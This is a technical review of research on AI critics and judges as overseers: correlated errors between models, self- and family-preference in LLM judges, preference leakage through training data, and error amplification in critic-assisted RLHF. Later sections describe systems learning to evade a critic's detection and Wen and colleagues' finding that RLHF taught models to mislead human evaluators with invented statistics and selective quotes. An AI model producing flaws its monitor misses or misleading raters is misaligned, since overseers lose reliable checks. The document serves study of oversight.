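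similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On multiple-choice questions with k options, two independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree by chance on a share of

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers those where both choose the same wrong option. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. With ten options and two models that are each 90% accurate, chance agreement is about 81%. If the models actually agree on 88% of questions, their similarity is 0.36. For two models that are each 50% accurate, chance agreement is about 28%, so they reach the same similarity by agreeing on only 54% of questions.

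The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Two models that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions therefore count as similar, even though their final answers differ. Models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing, whereas older measures treated any two errors as a match.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in more accurate groups made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The study doesn't establish why errors converge.

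In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong.

| Set of results | Models | Agreement if choices were random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Agreement was higher for two models from the same company, by 2.2 points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, models with the same basic architecture also agreed more, by 7.6 points. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with a rise of about 5.5 points, more than the difference for sharing a company. Two models with no publicly stated relationship, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong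 answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues tested how this affects grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The judge only compared answers, so a preference for familiar writing, which models may also have, can't explain the result.

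Some wrong answers are common across models, however. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of fifteen models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote therefore sometimes produced a wrong answer even when at least one model had given the right one.

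Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, estimated each question's difficulty from the remaining models' results to separate shared blind spots from hard questions and tempting answers. Their index gives more weight to joint failures on easy questions. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of failing an easy question. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time, so a joint failure, counted as 1, exceeds the expected value of 0.01 by 0.99. If each has an 80% chance of failing a hard question, the expected value is 0.64 and a joint failure exceeds it by only 0.36. With weights of 0.9 for the easy question and 0.2 for the hard one, the easy failure counts about twelve times as much.

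Kuai and colleagues studied 18 models from six families and found that the models failed together more often than difficulty could explain. The stronger this tendency was between a judge and the model it was judging, the more often the judge endorsed wrong answers. The correlation was about 0.5, and only slightly weaker on a separate set of mathematics problems.

### Newer models and the effect of family

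The leaderboard results come from older models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that choose the better of two answers. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Adjusting for difficulty made almost no difference.

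Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 5% of pairs, independently, and the key is wrong on 3%. Where the key is wrong, both judges would usually be right and so would both be scored as wrong, which would make their errors appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key hardly changed the correlation among weaker judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few false ones have little effect.

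*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A human rater may therefore be more independent of the evaluated system than an AI critic from another company, at least until the rater reads the critique.

If capable models make similar errors whoever builds them, how much does lineage add? The results conflict:

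- Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.
- Among smaller open models, they had predicted higher correlations within a family. On one set of answers the correlation was higher by 0.19, but on another it was lower by 0.08.
- Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Even near-twins therefore made many separate errors.
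- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors were strongly correlated, but not measurably more so within a family. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

All of these studies compare answers or choices, whereas a critic reads a finished answer and looks for flaws. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) comes closer, because its models checked other models' solutions. They were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and from models in the same family. Across families, too, a checker accepted more wrong answers the more closely it resembled the model that wrote them. The study supports choosing a dissimilar checker, but it can't show whether related checkers missed errors because they lacked the knowledge to see them or because the reasoning resembled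 their own.

Differences in ability might reduce the overlap more than differences in lineage. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading judges and small open ones. As in Ghanem's formula, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates plus a covariance. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation r, that comes to

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

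The leading judges were wrong on 11% of pairs on average, and the small judges on 34%. The average correlation among the leading judges was 0.44. When one leading judge is wrong, a second leading judge is right about 50% of the time, and a small judge about 57%. When the first judge is right, the second leading judge wrongly disagrees about 6% of the time, and the small judge about 33%. The small judge therefore catches slightly more errors but raises more than five times as many false alarms.

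### Sixty slips and forty misconceptions

Which critic finds more flaws depends on the kinds of errors the evaluated system makes. Suppose a batch of its answers contains 60 slips and 40 misconceptions. A related critic catches 80% of the slips and 20% of the misconceptions, while a weaker, unrelated critic catches 60% of each.

| | Slips caught | Misconceptions caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
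| Related critic | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56 |
| Unrelated critic | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60 |

The unrelated critic finds more flaws overall, even though it is worse at finding slips. In a test with 100 planted slips, the related critic would find 80 and the unrelated one 60, so the related critic would rank higher.

The same could happen in real tests, because planted flaws often resemble slips. When a contractor puts a bug into correct code that ChatGPT wrote, the model has already got that part right, so a related critic is likely to have the knowledge needed to find the bug. Misconceptions by definition concern things the model doesn't know, whereas planted flaws do so only by chance.

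Let m be the share of flaws that are misconceptions. The related critic catches a share of 0.8 − 0.6m of all flaws, which is more than the unrelated critic's 0.6 only if m is below one third. As the evaluated system improves, m may change. If a new version makes only 30 slips but keeps all 40 misconceptions, the related critic catches 32 flaws and the unrelated one 42. The related critic still catches the same share of each kind of flaw, but the slips it is good at finding have become rarer.

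The rates in this example are invented, and experiments have only begun to measure real ones. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. In a new conversation, the same model reviewed the work about as well as GPT-5.4 did, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, and the difference could have been chance. The two models found partly different errors. One review by each caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain might come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews and had to discard one run of doubtful origin, so the result needs repeating.

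*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of programs without running them and produced a final version of each program, which was graded with hidden tests.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken |
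|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own failures, so many of them were probably slips. Some of the repairs may have come just from having a second attempt. Both reviewers found Claude's few failures harder to repair.

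If reviewers do worse on programs from their own lineage, Claude's advantage over GPT-5.5 should be smaller on Claude's own programs. This was true of repairs. Claude repaired 15 percentage points more of GPT-5.5's failures than GPT-5.5 did, while the two did equally well on Claude's failures. But Claude had only ten failures, so this could easily be luck. The final pass rate showed the opposite pattern. Claude's advantage as a reviewer was 5 points on GPT-5.5's programs and 9 on its own, because GPT-5.5 broke so many of Claude's correct programs. A different reviewer may bring new knowledge, but it can also mistake a correct solution for an error.

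### Reviews of code that Codex wrote

The closest evidence from everyday use comes from OpenAI's Codex reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as the Codex code generator. Trębacz and colleagues compare its reviews of changes that Codex wrote with its reviews of changes that people wrote.

| Measure | Codex-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that receive a comment | 36% | not reported |
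| Comments that lead to an edit | 46% | 53% |
| Recall on known bugs | lower | higher |

Recall also fell faster on Codex-written code when the reviewer had less computing power for each change. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" and take this as a sign that sharing a model has not seriously weakened oversight. They acknowledge that the two kinds of change may differ in ways that affect the comparison, and that Codex-written code may be harder to check.

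A shared blind spot could explain the lower recall on Codex-written code, but so could several other things. Codex may already have removed the obvious bugs while writing, leaving only subtle ones. People may give Codex different tasks from those they do themselves. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz also raises the possibility that the generator writes code that escapes the reviewer "by default", because both are parts of one model. OpenAI tries to train the reviewer to treat code the same way whoever wrote it. This should limit any leniency towards the model's own style, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

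The difference between 46% and 53% is even harder to interpret. People may understand code they asked Codex to write less well than code they wrote themselves, so they may ignore a correct comment or accept a wrong one. If the bugs in Codex-written code are less serious, people may also decide more often that a fix isn't worth the trouble.

The rate also leaves out bugs the reviewer never mentioned, which could hide a large difference between the two groups. Suppose human-written and Codex-written changes contain 100 bugs each. The reviewer finds 80 in the human-written changes and 40 in the Codex-written ones, and programmers fix half of what it reports in both. The share of comments that lead to edits would be 50% for both groups, although the reviewer missed three times as many bugs in the Codex-written code.

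The recall test should reveal such a difference, but it is limited by how OpenAI chose the known bugs. They came from comments by an earlier generation of reviewer that people had confirmed, so the test excludes any bug the earlier reviewer couldn't recognise, including those the current reviewer also misses. Suppose Codex-written code contains 100 bugs, and 40 of them come from misconceptions that both generations of reviewer share. The test can then include at most the other 60. If it includes all 60 and the current reviewer finds 54, the reviewer's measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 54%.

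## Whether models favour text from their own family

A critic may notice a flaw but understate its severity because the answer resembles its own writing. It might call the "/safedir" loophole a security hole in unfamiliar code but a minor weakness in code like its own. A model's tendency to favour its own text is called self-preference or self-bias, and its tendency to favour text from related models is called family bias.

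Nearly all the evidence comes from AI judges, models that score an answer or choose the better of two. Their bias is hard to measure because a strong model's high scores for its own answers may be deserved. Comparing those scores with people's scores for the same answers isn't enough to show that a judge favours its own, since some judges score every model's answers higher than people do.

### Controlling for quality

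Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, combined both comparisons in one regression. Slightly simplified, the score that a judge gives an answer is

score = a + b × human score + g × own + f × family + error

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. The constant a is how high the judge scores in general, b is how closely its scores follow human scores, g is its self-bias and f is its family bias. For example, if a = 0, b = 0.8 and g = 0.25, and people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to an answer it wrote and 0.40 to one from an unrelated model.

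Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral each answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated every answer on six qualities, such as correctness and completeness, and the same nine models acted as judges.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted, especially on whether they stuck to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

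The self-bias was about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, which is small but enough to decide a close comparison between two good models. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was larger on correctness than on most other qualities. Correctness seems to leave less room for taste, so part of this bias may come from judges failing to detect errors in their own answers, which would make them score those answers too high regardless of style.

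The correction depends on the accuracy of the human scores. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, and agreement beyond chance was low. Suppose a judge has no bias, its own answers really are 0.05 better than the others, and only 60% of the variation in human scores reflects real quality. The regression then attributes 60% of the advantage to quality and the remaining 0.02 to self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy ratings can inflate their estimates. But the pattern remained when they replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges of another family.

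### Comparing judges on the same answers

Another correction compares how judges from different families rate the same answers, so it needs no human scores. If a Qwen judge rates a set of Qwen answers higher than a Yi judge does, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Who Judges Matters* to four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts. They saw each pair in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments in total. No judge compared answers it had written itself.

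Let P(j, c) be the share of comparisons that answers from family c win when family j is judging, with ties counting as half. The lift for family f is

lift = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
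| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The lift averages 6.7 points. It would have been badly misleading to simply measure how much more a judge supports its own family than it supports other families. That measure gives 16 points for Qwen and slightly less than zero for Yi, largely because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

The corrected measure can show a lift for a neutral judge, because one answer's win is another's loss. Suppose the Llama judge is neutral, while the Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges each favour their own family by 9 points. Llama answers then lose 9 points of support from each of those judges when they face an answer from that judge's family, which is a third of the time. Their average support from those judges falls by 3 points, so the Llama judge appears to have a lift of 3 points. If each judge's only bias is towards its own family, the lifts in the table correspond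 to a bias of about 7 points for Gemma, 6 for Qwen and Yi, and 1 for Llama. The low figure for Llama fits *Play Favorites*, which found no family bias among Llama judges.

Awuni and colleagues added the human verdict to their statistical model for 248 comparisons on which two human annotators agreed, and the family effect was almost unchanged. However, the judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the answers changed places. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which removes the preference for whichever answer comes first but also hides any family preference in those pairs.

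One explanation for the lift is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment given the text before it, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to that model. Judges gave the words and fragments in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, because the qualities that make an answer predictable to a judge may also be the ones that make the judge rate it highly. But the result suggests that a judge can favour its own family's text without recognising it, and may also prefer familiar text from an unrelated model.

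### Passing a criterion that the answer fails

An overall preference could come from tone or layout without affecting how a judge treats particular flaws. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied a task closer to a critic's work. Their judges used rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that an answer either meets or fails. Some criteria were objective enough for a program to check.

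Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when they or a model from their family had written the answer. With an increase of that size, a judge that wrongly passes 20% of failures in other models' answers would pass more than 30% in its own. The result held after controlling for difficulty and judge quality. The bias was about as strong as when judges gave one overall score, but clearly weaker than when they chose between two answers. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

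This result is the most relevant to critics, because checking whether an answer meets a criterion resembles looking for a flaw. But it doesn't show that the judges noticed the failures and excused them. A model that miscounts words may write a text that is too long, then miscount it the same way when judging it. That would be a shared error, like those Kuai and colleagues measured, rather than favour.

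The rubric also specified what each judge should check. A critic has to decide what deserves a comment, so a preference has more opportunities to affect its output. But a developer can instruct a critic to look for problems, which a judge has no particular reason to do.

### Preferences passed on through training data

Many developers train one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). If the teacher later judges the student's answers, those answers may share the teacher's own habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

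In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, then asked the teachers to compare the resulting students. Take students A and B with teachers A and B. Let w(A, A) be student A's win rate when its own teacher judges, and m(A) its average win rate under the two teachers. The preference leakage score is

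score = ½ × [ (w(A, A) − m(A)) / m(A) + (w(B, B) − m(B)) / m(B) ]

In one test, the student of GPT-4o won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini did, an average of 45.95%. Its win rate under its own teacher was therefore 19.9% above its average. The student of Gemini won 63.2% when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o did, so its win rate under its own teacher was 16.9% above its average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

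When every comparison has a winner, the formula simplifies to

score = D / (4m(1 − m))

where D is the difference between the two judges' win rates for one student and m is the average of those rates. If the students are equally good, m is ½ and the score equals D. A score of 20% therefore means that changing the judge moves a student's win rate by about 20 points. It doesn't show how much of the movement comes from each judge.

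The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using students built on Mistral 7B, a small open model:

| Who wrote the student's training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series, such as GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo judging | 8.9% |
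| A model from another series in the judge's family, such as GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo judging | 2.8% |

An extra generation of training barely reduced the preference. It was much smaller when the judge and teacher had only their family in common. However, the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also older and less capable. A judge that often chooses at random would score close to zero whatever its relation to the student, so the table may exaggerate how much a more distant relation reduces the preference.

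The choice of families mattered as much as the degree of relation. With the same small student models, the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%, but GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%. When people compared some of the answers, Gemini was the most biased towards its student and Llama the least.

In a second experiment, students first learned from human-written text, and the teacher then only chose between pairs of answers. The score fell to 5.2%. Learning from a model's choices therefore passed on less of this preference than learning to imitate its text, at least in one round of training.

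The judges could hardly tell which answers came from their own students. The answers did have recognisable features, though, because a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Rewriting could also have removed some real quality, but the result suggests that style accounts for much of the preference. The effect was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

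Telling the judge to be impartial didn't help. On comparisons that people had already judged, Li and colleagues measured how much more often the judge's errors favoured related text than went against it. The gap was 17.8 points without the instruction and 18.3 with it. Estimating the bias from similar examples and subtracting it reduced the gap to 7.3 points. That correction is hard to apply to a critic because it adjusts a numerical score, and leniency in a written comment can't be subtracted in the same way.

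Some traits can pass between models through text that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models trained on the numbers acquired the fondness, even after the researchers filtered out anything that referred to it. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. A developer who trains a critic on the evaluated system's outputs could therefore pass on a preference that nobody would find by reading the data.

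The transfer happened through training, between networks that started from the same base. A person reading a few comments goes through nothing comparable, so the result doesn't mean that a critique can give a rater a hidden preference. A critique can influence a rater through what it mentions, leaves out and emphasises, and a hidden trait in the critic would matter only if it changed one of those.

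### When models judge feedback instead of answers

The bias may also be weak in tasks closer to criticism. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges to choose the more constructive of two pieces of feedback on a story. Smaller models from the same three families had written much of the feedback. The judges showed only minor family biases, although two of the three families showed sizeable lifts in Awuni and colleagues' experiment.

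The two studies measured bias differently, so this result doesn't directly contradict the other. It also concerns models that judge feedback, which would matter if a model ranked critiques before a rater saw them. Whether a critic is lenient towards a related model's answer is a separate question.

### From a judge's score to a rater's verdict

None of these studies had people judge answers with the help of a critique. A model judge's bias would affect an assisted rater's verdict only if the critic had the same bias, the bias changed the critique, and the rater failed to correct for it.

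A judge can express a slight preference by giving 0.97 instead of 0.95, but a critic has no score to adjust. If a developer's search makes the critic write about four comments on every answer, as with CriticGPT, it can be lenient only in which flaws it chooses and how serious it calls them. A small preference may change neither, but it could also decide which of two flaws gets the last comment, leaving the other out of the critique entirely.

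OpenAI's summary experiment does not rule out leniency, because it compared a related critic with no critic. The critic lowered raters' average mark for its own model's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9. If an unrelated critic had lowered the average to 4.5, the related one would have been lenient by 0.4 points, even though it made raters harsher. A critic can therefore make raters stricter overall while steering them away from the flaws typical of its own family, so checking for bias requires examining which flaws it raises.

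A rough calculation shows how much an omission could matter. Suppose an unrelated critic leaves out 20% of serious flaws and a related one 30%, the same relative increase as in the rubric study. Raters accept 90% of the comments about real flaws, and find 10% of the flaws that the critique leaves out. They would then report

- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of serious flaws with the unrelated critic
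- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% with the related critic

If raters searched the rest of the answer carefully and found 40% of the omitted flaws, the figures would be 80% and 75%. That would reduce the effect of the bias from 8 points to 5, but raters would have to find omitted flaws as often as mentioned ones to remove it.

Raters can more easily correct the critic when it mentions a flaw but plays it down. Once they read that the function accepts "/safedir_old", they can decide for themselves that this is serious. But that requires some knowledge of security, and the over-reliance found in fact-checking suggests that many would accept the critic's assessment. Raters in the summary experiment rarely edited the comments they used, so mild wording would often have stayed in their lists.

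A critic's bias toward its own model family may not affect training, even if it influences the rater. In RLHF, raters usually compare two answers from the same system. If the critic makes both look better by the same amount, the rater will still prefer the same answer. The same bias would matter if raters compared that system with a competitor or scored each answer separately.

A critic's preference for familiar text would not cancel out when a rater compares two answers from the same system, because one answer may be typical of the system's writing while the other takes an unusual approach. If the typical answer is more predictable to the critic and its critique of that answer is milder, the rater may prefer that answer even when the unusual one is better.

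## What repeated training on critic-assisted verdicts does

A critic's mistake about one answer misleads the raters who read the critique. When a developer trains the evaluated system on thousands of assisted verdicts, the system can learn a mistake that the critic keeps making. If the developer then builds the next critic from that system, the new critic can inherit the mistake.

### One round of training

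Take the JavaScript misconception again, in which a model counts months from 1 instead of 0. Assume that the system is inconsistent, so it sometimes writes correct code anyway. One round of training could then go as follows:

1. The evaluated system writes two versions of a function that should return a date in March. One gives the month as 2, which is right. The other gives it as 3, which produces a date in April.
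2. The critic, trained from the same checkpoint, comments on both versions. It objects that the correct one returns a date in February, and it finds nothing wrong with the other. The critic's error enters here. Running the two functions would expose it.
3. A rater reads the critiques and picks the better version. A rater who knows the language or looks up the rule will reject the objection, and the error goes no further. Any other rater will probably prefer the wrong version.
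4. The developer trains a reward model on the verdicts. One bad verdict among thousands hardly matters, but if the critic raises the same objection every time, the reward model learns to score correct dates lower. Verdicts from experts would counteract this if the developer mixed in enough of them.
5. The developer trains the system to earn higher scores, and it writes the wrong version more often. Program tests before release would reveal the change.
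6. The developer builds the next critic from the new system, so the critic starts out with a stronger form of the misconception. Starting from an older checkpoint would at least keep out what this round added.

If the critic had not commented on either version, raters who don't know the rule would have split about evenly, and training would not have favoured the wrong one. The error therefore spreads when the critic wrongly flags the correct version, but not when it only misses the flaw. Once every sample has the wrong numbering, raters have no correct version to compare it with, so more verdicts of the same kind can neither spread the error further nor correct it.

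### Errors that don't average out

Developers can reduce the effect of raters' mistakes by averaging several verdicts, but this works less well when all the raters have read the same critique. Treat a rater's mark as the answer's true quality plus an error. Say that an unassisted rater's error has a variance of 1 and is independent of other raters' errors. The critic cuts the rater's own error variance to 0.25, but it adds an error with a variance of 0.25 that all its readers share. The average of n marks then has an error variance of

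- 1/n without the critic
- 0.25/n + 0.25 with the critic

| Raters | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Using the critic gives better results with one rater but worse results with five. With the critic, the variance never falls below 0.25, however many raters the developer adds.

These numbers are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the result. With five raters, the critic helps if its shared error has a variance below 0.15. It also helps if unassisted raters already share more than an eighth of their error variance. They may well do so, since a confident tone or an obscure library can mislead all of them in the same way. If each rater saw a critique with an independent error, the average of five would have a variance of 0.10. Several critiques sampled from one critic would give a variance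 somewhere in between, because they share the model's consistent errors.

Shared errors also matter when the developer collects only one verdict on each answer, because training the reward model on all the verdicts together does much of the averaging. This largely cancels out the critic's mistakes that depend on incidental details of a particular answer, but not an objection that it makes to every correct date. Such an objection is one of the "new consistent biases in labels" that McAleese and colleagues warn about.

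A small bias in the verdicts can become a large one in the system. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work this out for a different source of shared error, the stress of raters who work under the same bad conditions. They present that source as an untested hypothesis, but their algebra applies to any consistent shift in the verdicts. Suppose raters would choose each of two versions half the time, and a shared influence raises the choice of one version to 53%. A reward model that fits the verdicts exactly then scores that version higher by

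log(0.53/0.47) − log(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.12

If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds that the system writes the favoured version by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting system. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 3.3, so a system that wrote each version half the time would write the favoured one 77% of the time after training. If the developer repeats the round from the new system with the same bias in the reward, the figure rises to 92%. A stronger penalty limits the drift but also limits what the system can learn from correct verdicts.

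### Selecting the answers that score best

None of this means that a developer should prefer raters without a critic. More accurate verdicts select better answers, as a standard result about normal distributions shows. Let the system write n answers, with qualities and rating errors that are normally distributed and independent. The developer keeps the answer with the highest mark, whose expected quality, measured from the system's average, is

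m(n) × V_q / √(V_q + V_e)

Here V_q is the variance of quality, V_e is the variance of the rating error, and m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 answers, m is about 1.77. With V_q = 1, the expected quality is 1.25 if the error variance is 1, and 1.58 if a better critic reduces the error variance to 0.25.

The winner's mark is also too high, because selection favours lucky errors as well as good answers. With an error variance of 1, the winner's expected mark is 2.50, of which 1.25 is error. With a variance of 0.25, the expected mark is 1.98, of which 0.40 is error.

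According to this formula, choosing among more answers always raises quality, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments further optimisation eventually lowered it. The formula assumes that the answers come from a fixed system whose errors don't depend on the critic. Training changes the system, which can learn to produce the errors that the critic misses.

This can happen through simple filtering. Suppose 20% of answers have a type of flaw the critic catches 90% of the time, another 10% have a type it catches 10% of the time, and the rest have no flaws. The critic raises no false alarms, and raters accept everything it reports. After each round, the developer discards the answers with a reported flaw and trains the system to imitate the remaining ones.

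| | Easily caught flaws | Rarely caught flaws | Flaws the critic reports | Critic's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% of answers | 10% | 19% | 63% |
| After one round | 2.5% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 25% |
| After two rounds | 0.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 12% |

Training reduces the share of flawed answers from 30% to under 11%. But the critic's recall also falls, from 63% to 12%, even though the critic has not changed. A developer who relied on its reports would believe that only 1.3% of answers were still flawed.

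The result is worse if the critic objects to correct answers, as in the JavaScript example. Suppose one answer in eight has the wrong numbering and the others are correct, and assisted raters approve 95% of the wrong answers but only 80% of the correct ones. The ratio of wrong to correct answers grows by about 19% in each round, and after ten rounds 44% of the answers are wrong.

Even without training, a system can also lead its critic to accept a flawed answer by revising it repeatedly. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for open problems in mathematics in which a critic comments on successive drafts of a proof. On one problem, a critic that had seen the earlier drafts accepted the proof in seven different iterations. A fresh critic that had not seen them rejected all seven versions, and human referees agreed that the proof was incomplete. Seeing the earlier drafts may have biased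 the first critic, or the revisions may have removed only the faults it noticed. Using a fresh critic did not prevent false alarms. On another problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees considered it correct apart from minor revisions.

### Wrong answers that people approved

The best-known evidence that training on human approval produces misleading answers is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which did not involve critics. People judged a system's answers before and after feedback training. In one task, the system chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people approved answers overall, and how often they approved wrong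 answers to questions that the system got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

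Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained system and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges weren't putting in less effort. The trained system used invented statistics and selective quotes to defend wrong answers about stories. Its wrong programs were more tangled, so the students relied on their own tests, which those programs often passed. In one example, a program from the trained system passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% of the full set for a program from the original system.

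As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained systems on actual correctness. These systems became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This supports the explanation that the flawed reward caused the problem.

But the flaws in the reward were more severe than the study suggested. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reran one of the experiments. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but the code cut them off after 482 during training, so the system usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could only score arguments on how convincing they sounded. In the rerun, the system chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, whatever the story.

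Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a system that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward. When they cut the stories again in this setup, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore can't explain the original result, and the experiment doesn't show which of the other changes mattered.

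Chandna and colleagues corrected only the experiment with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the system to read in full, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in that task. Wen and colleagues reply that many developers also cut off long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it.

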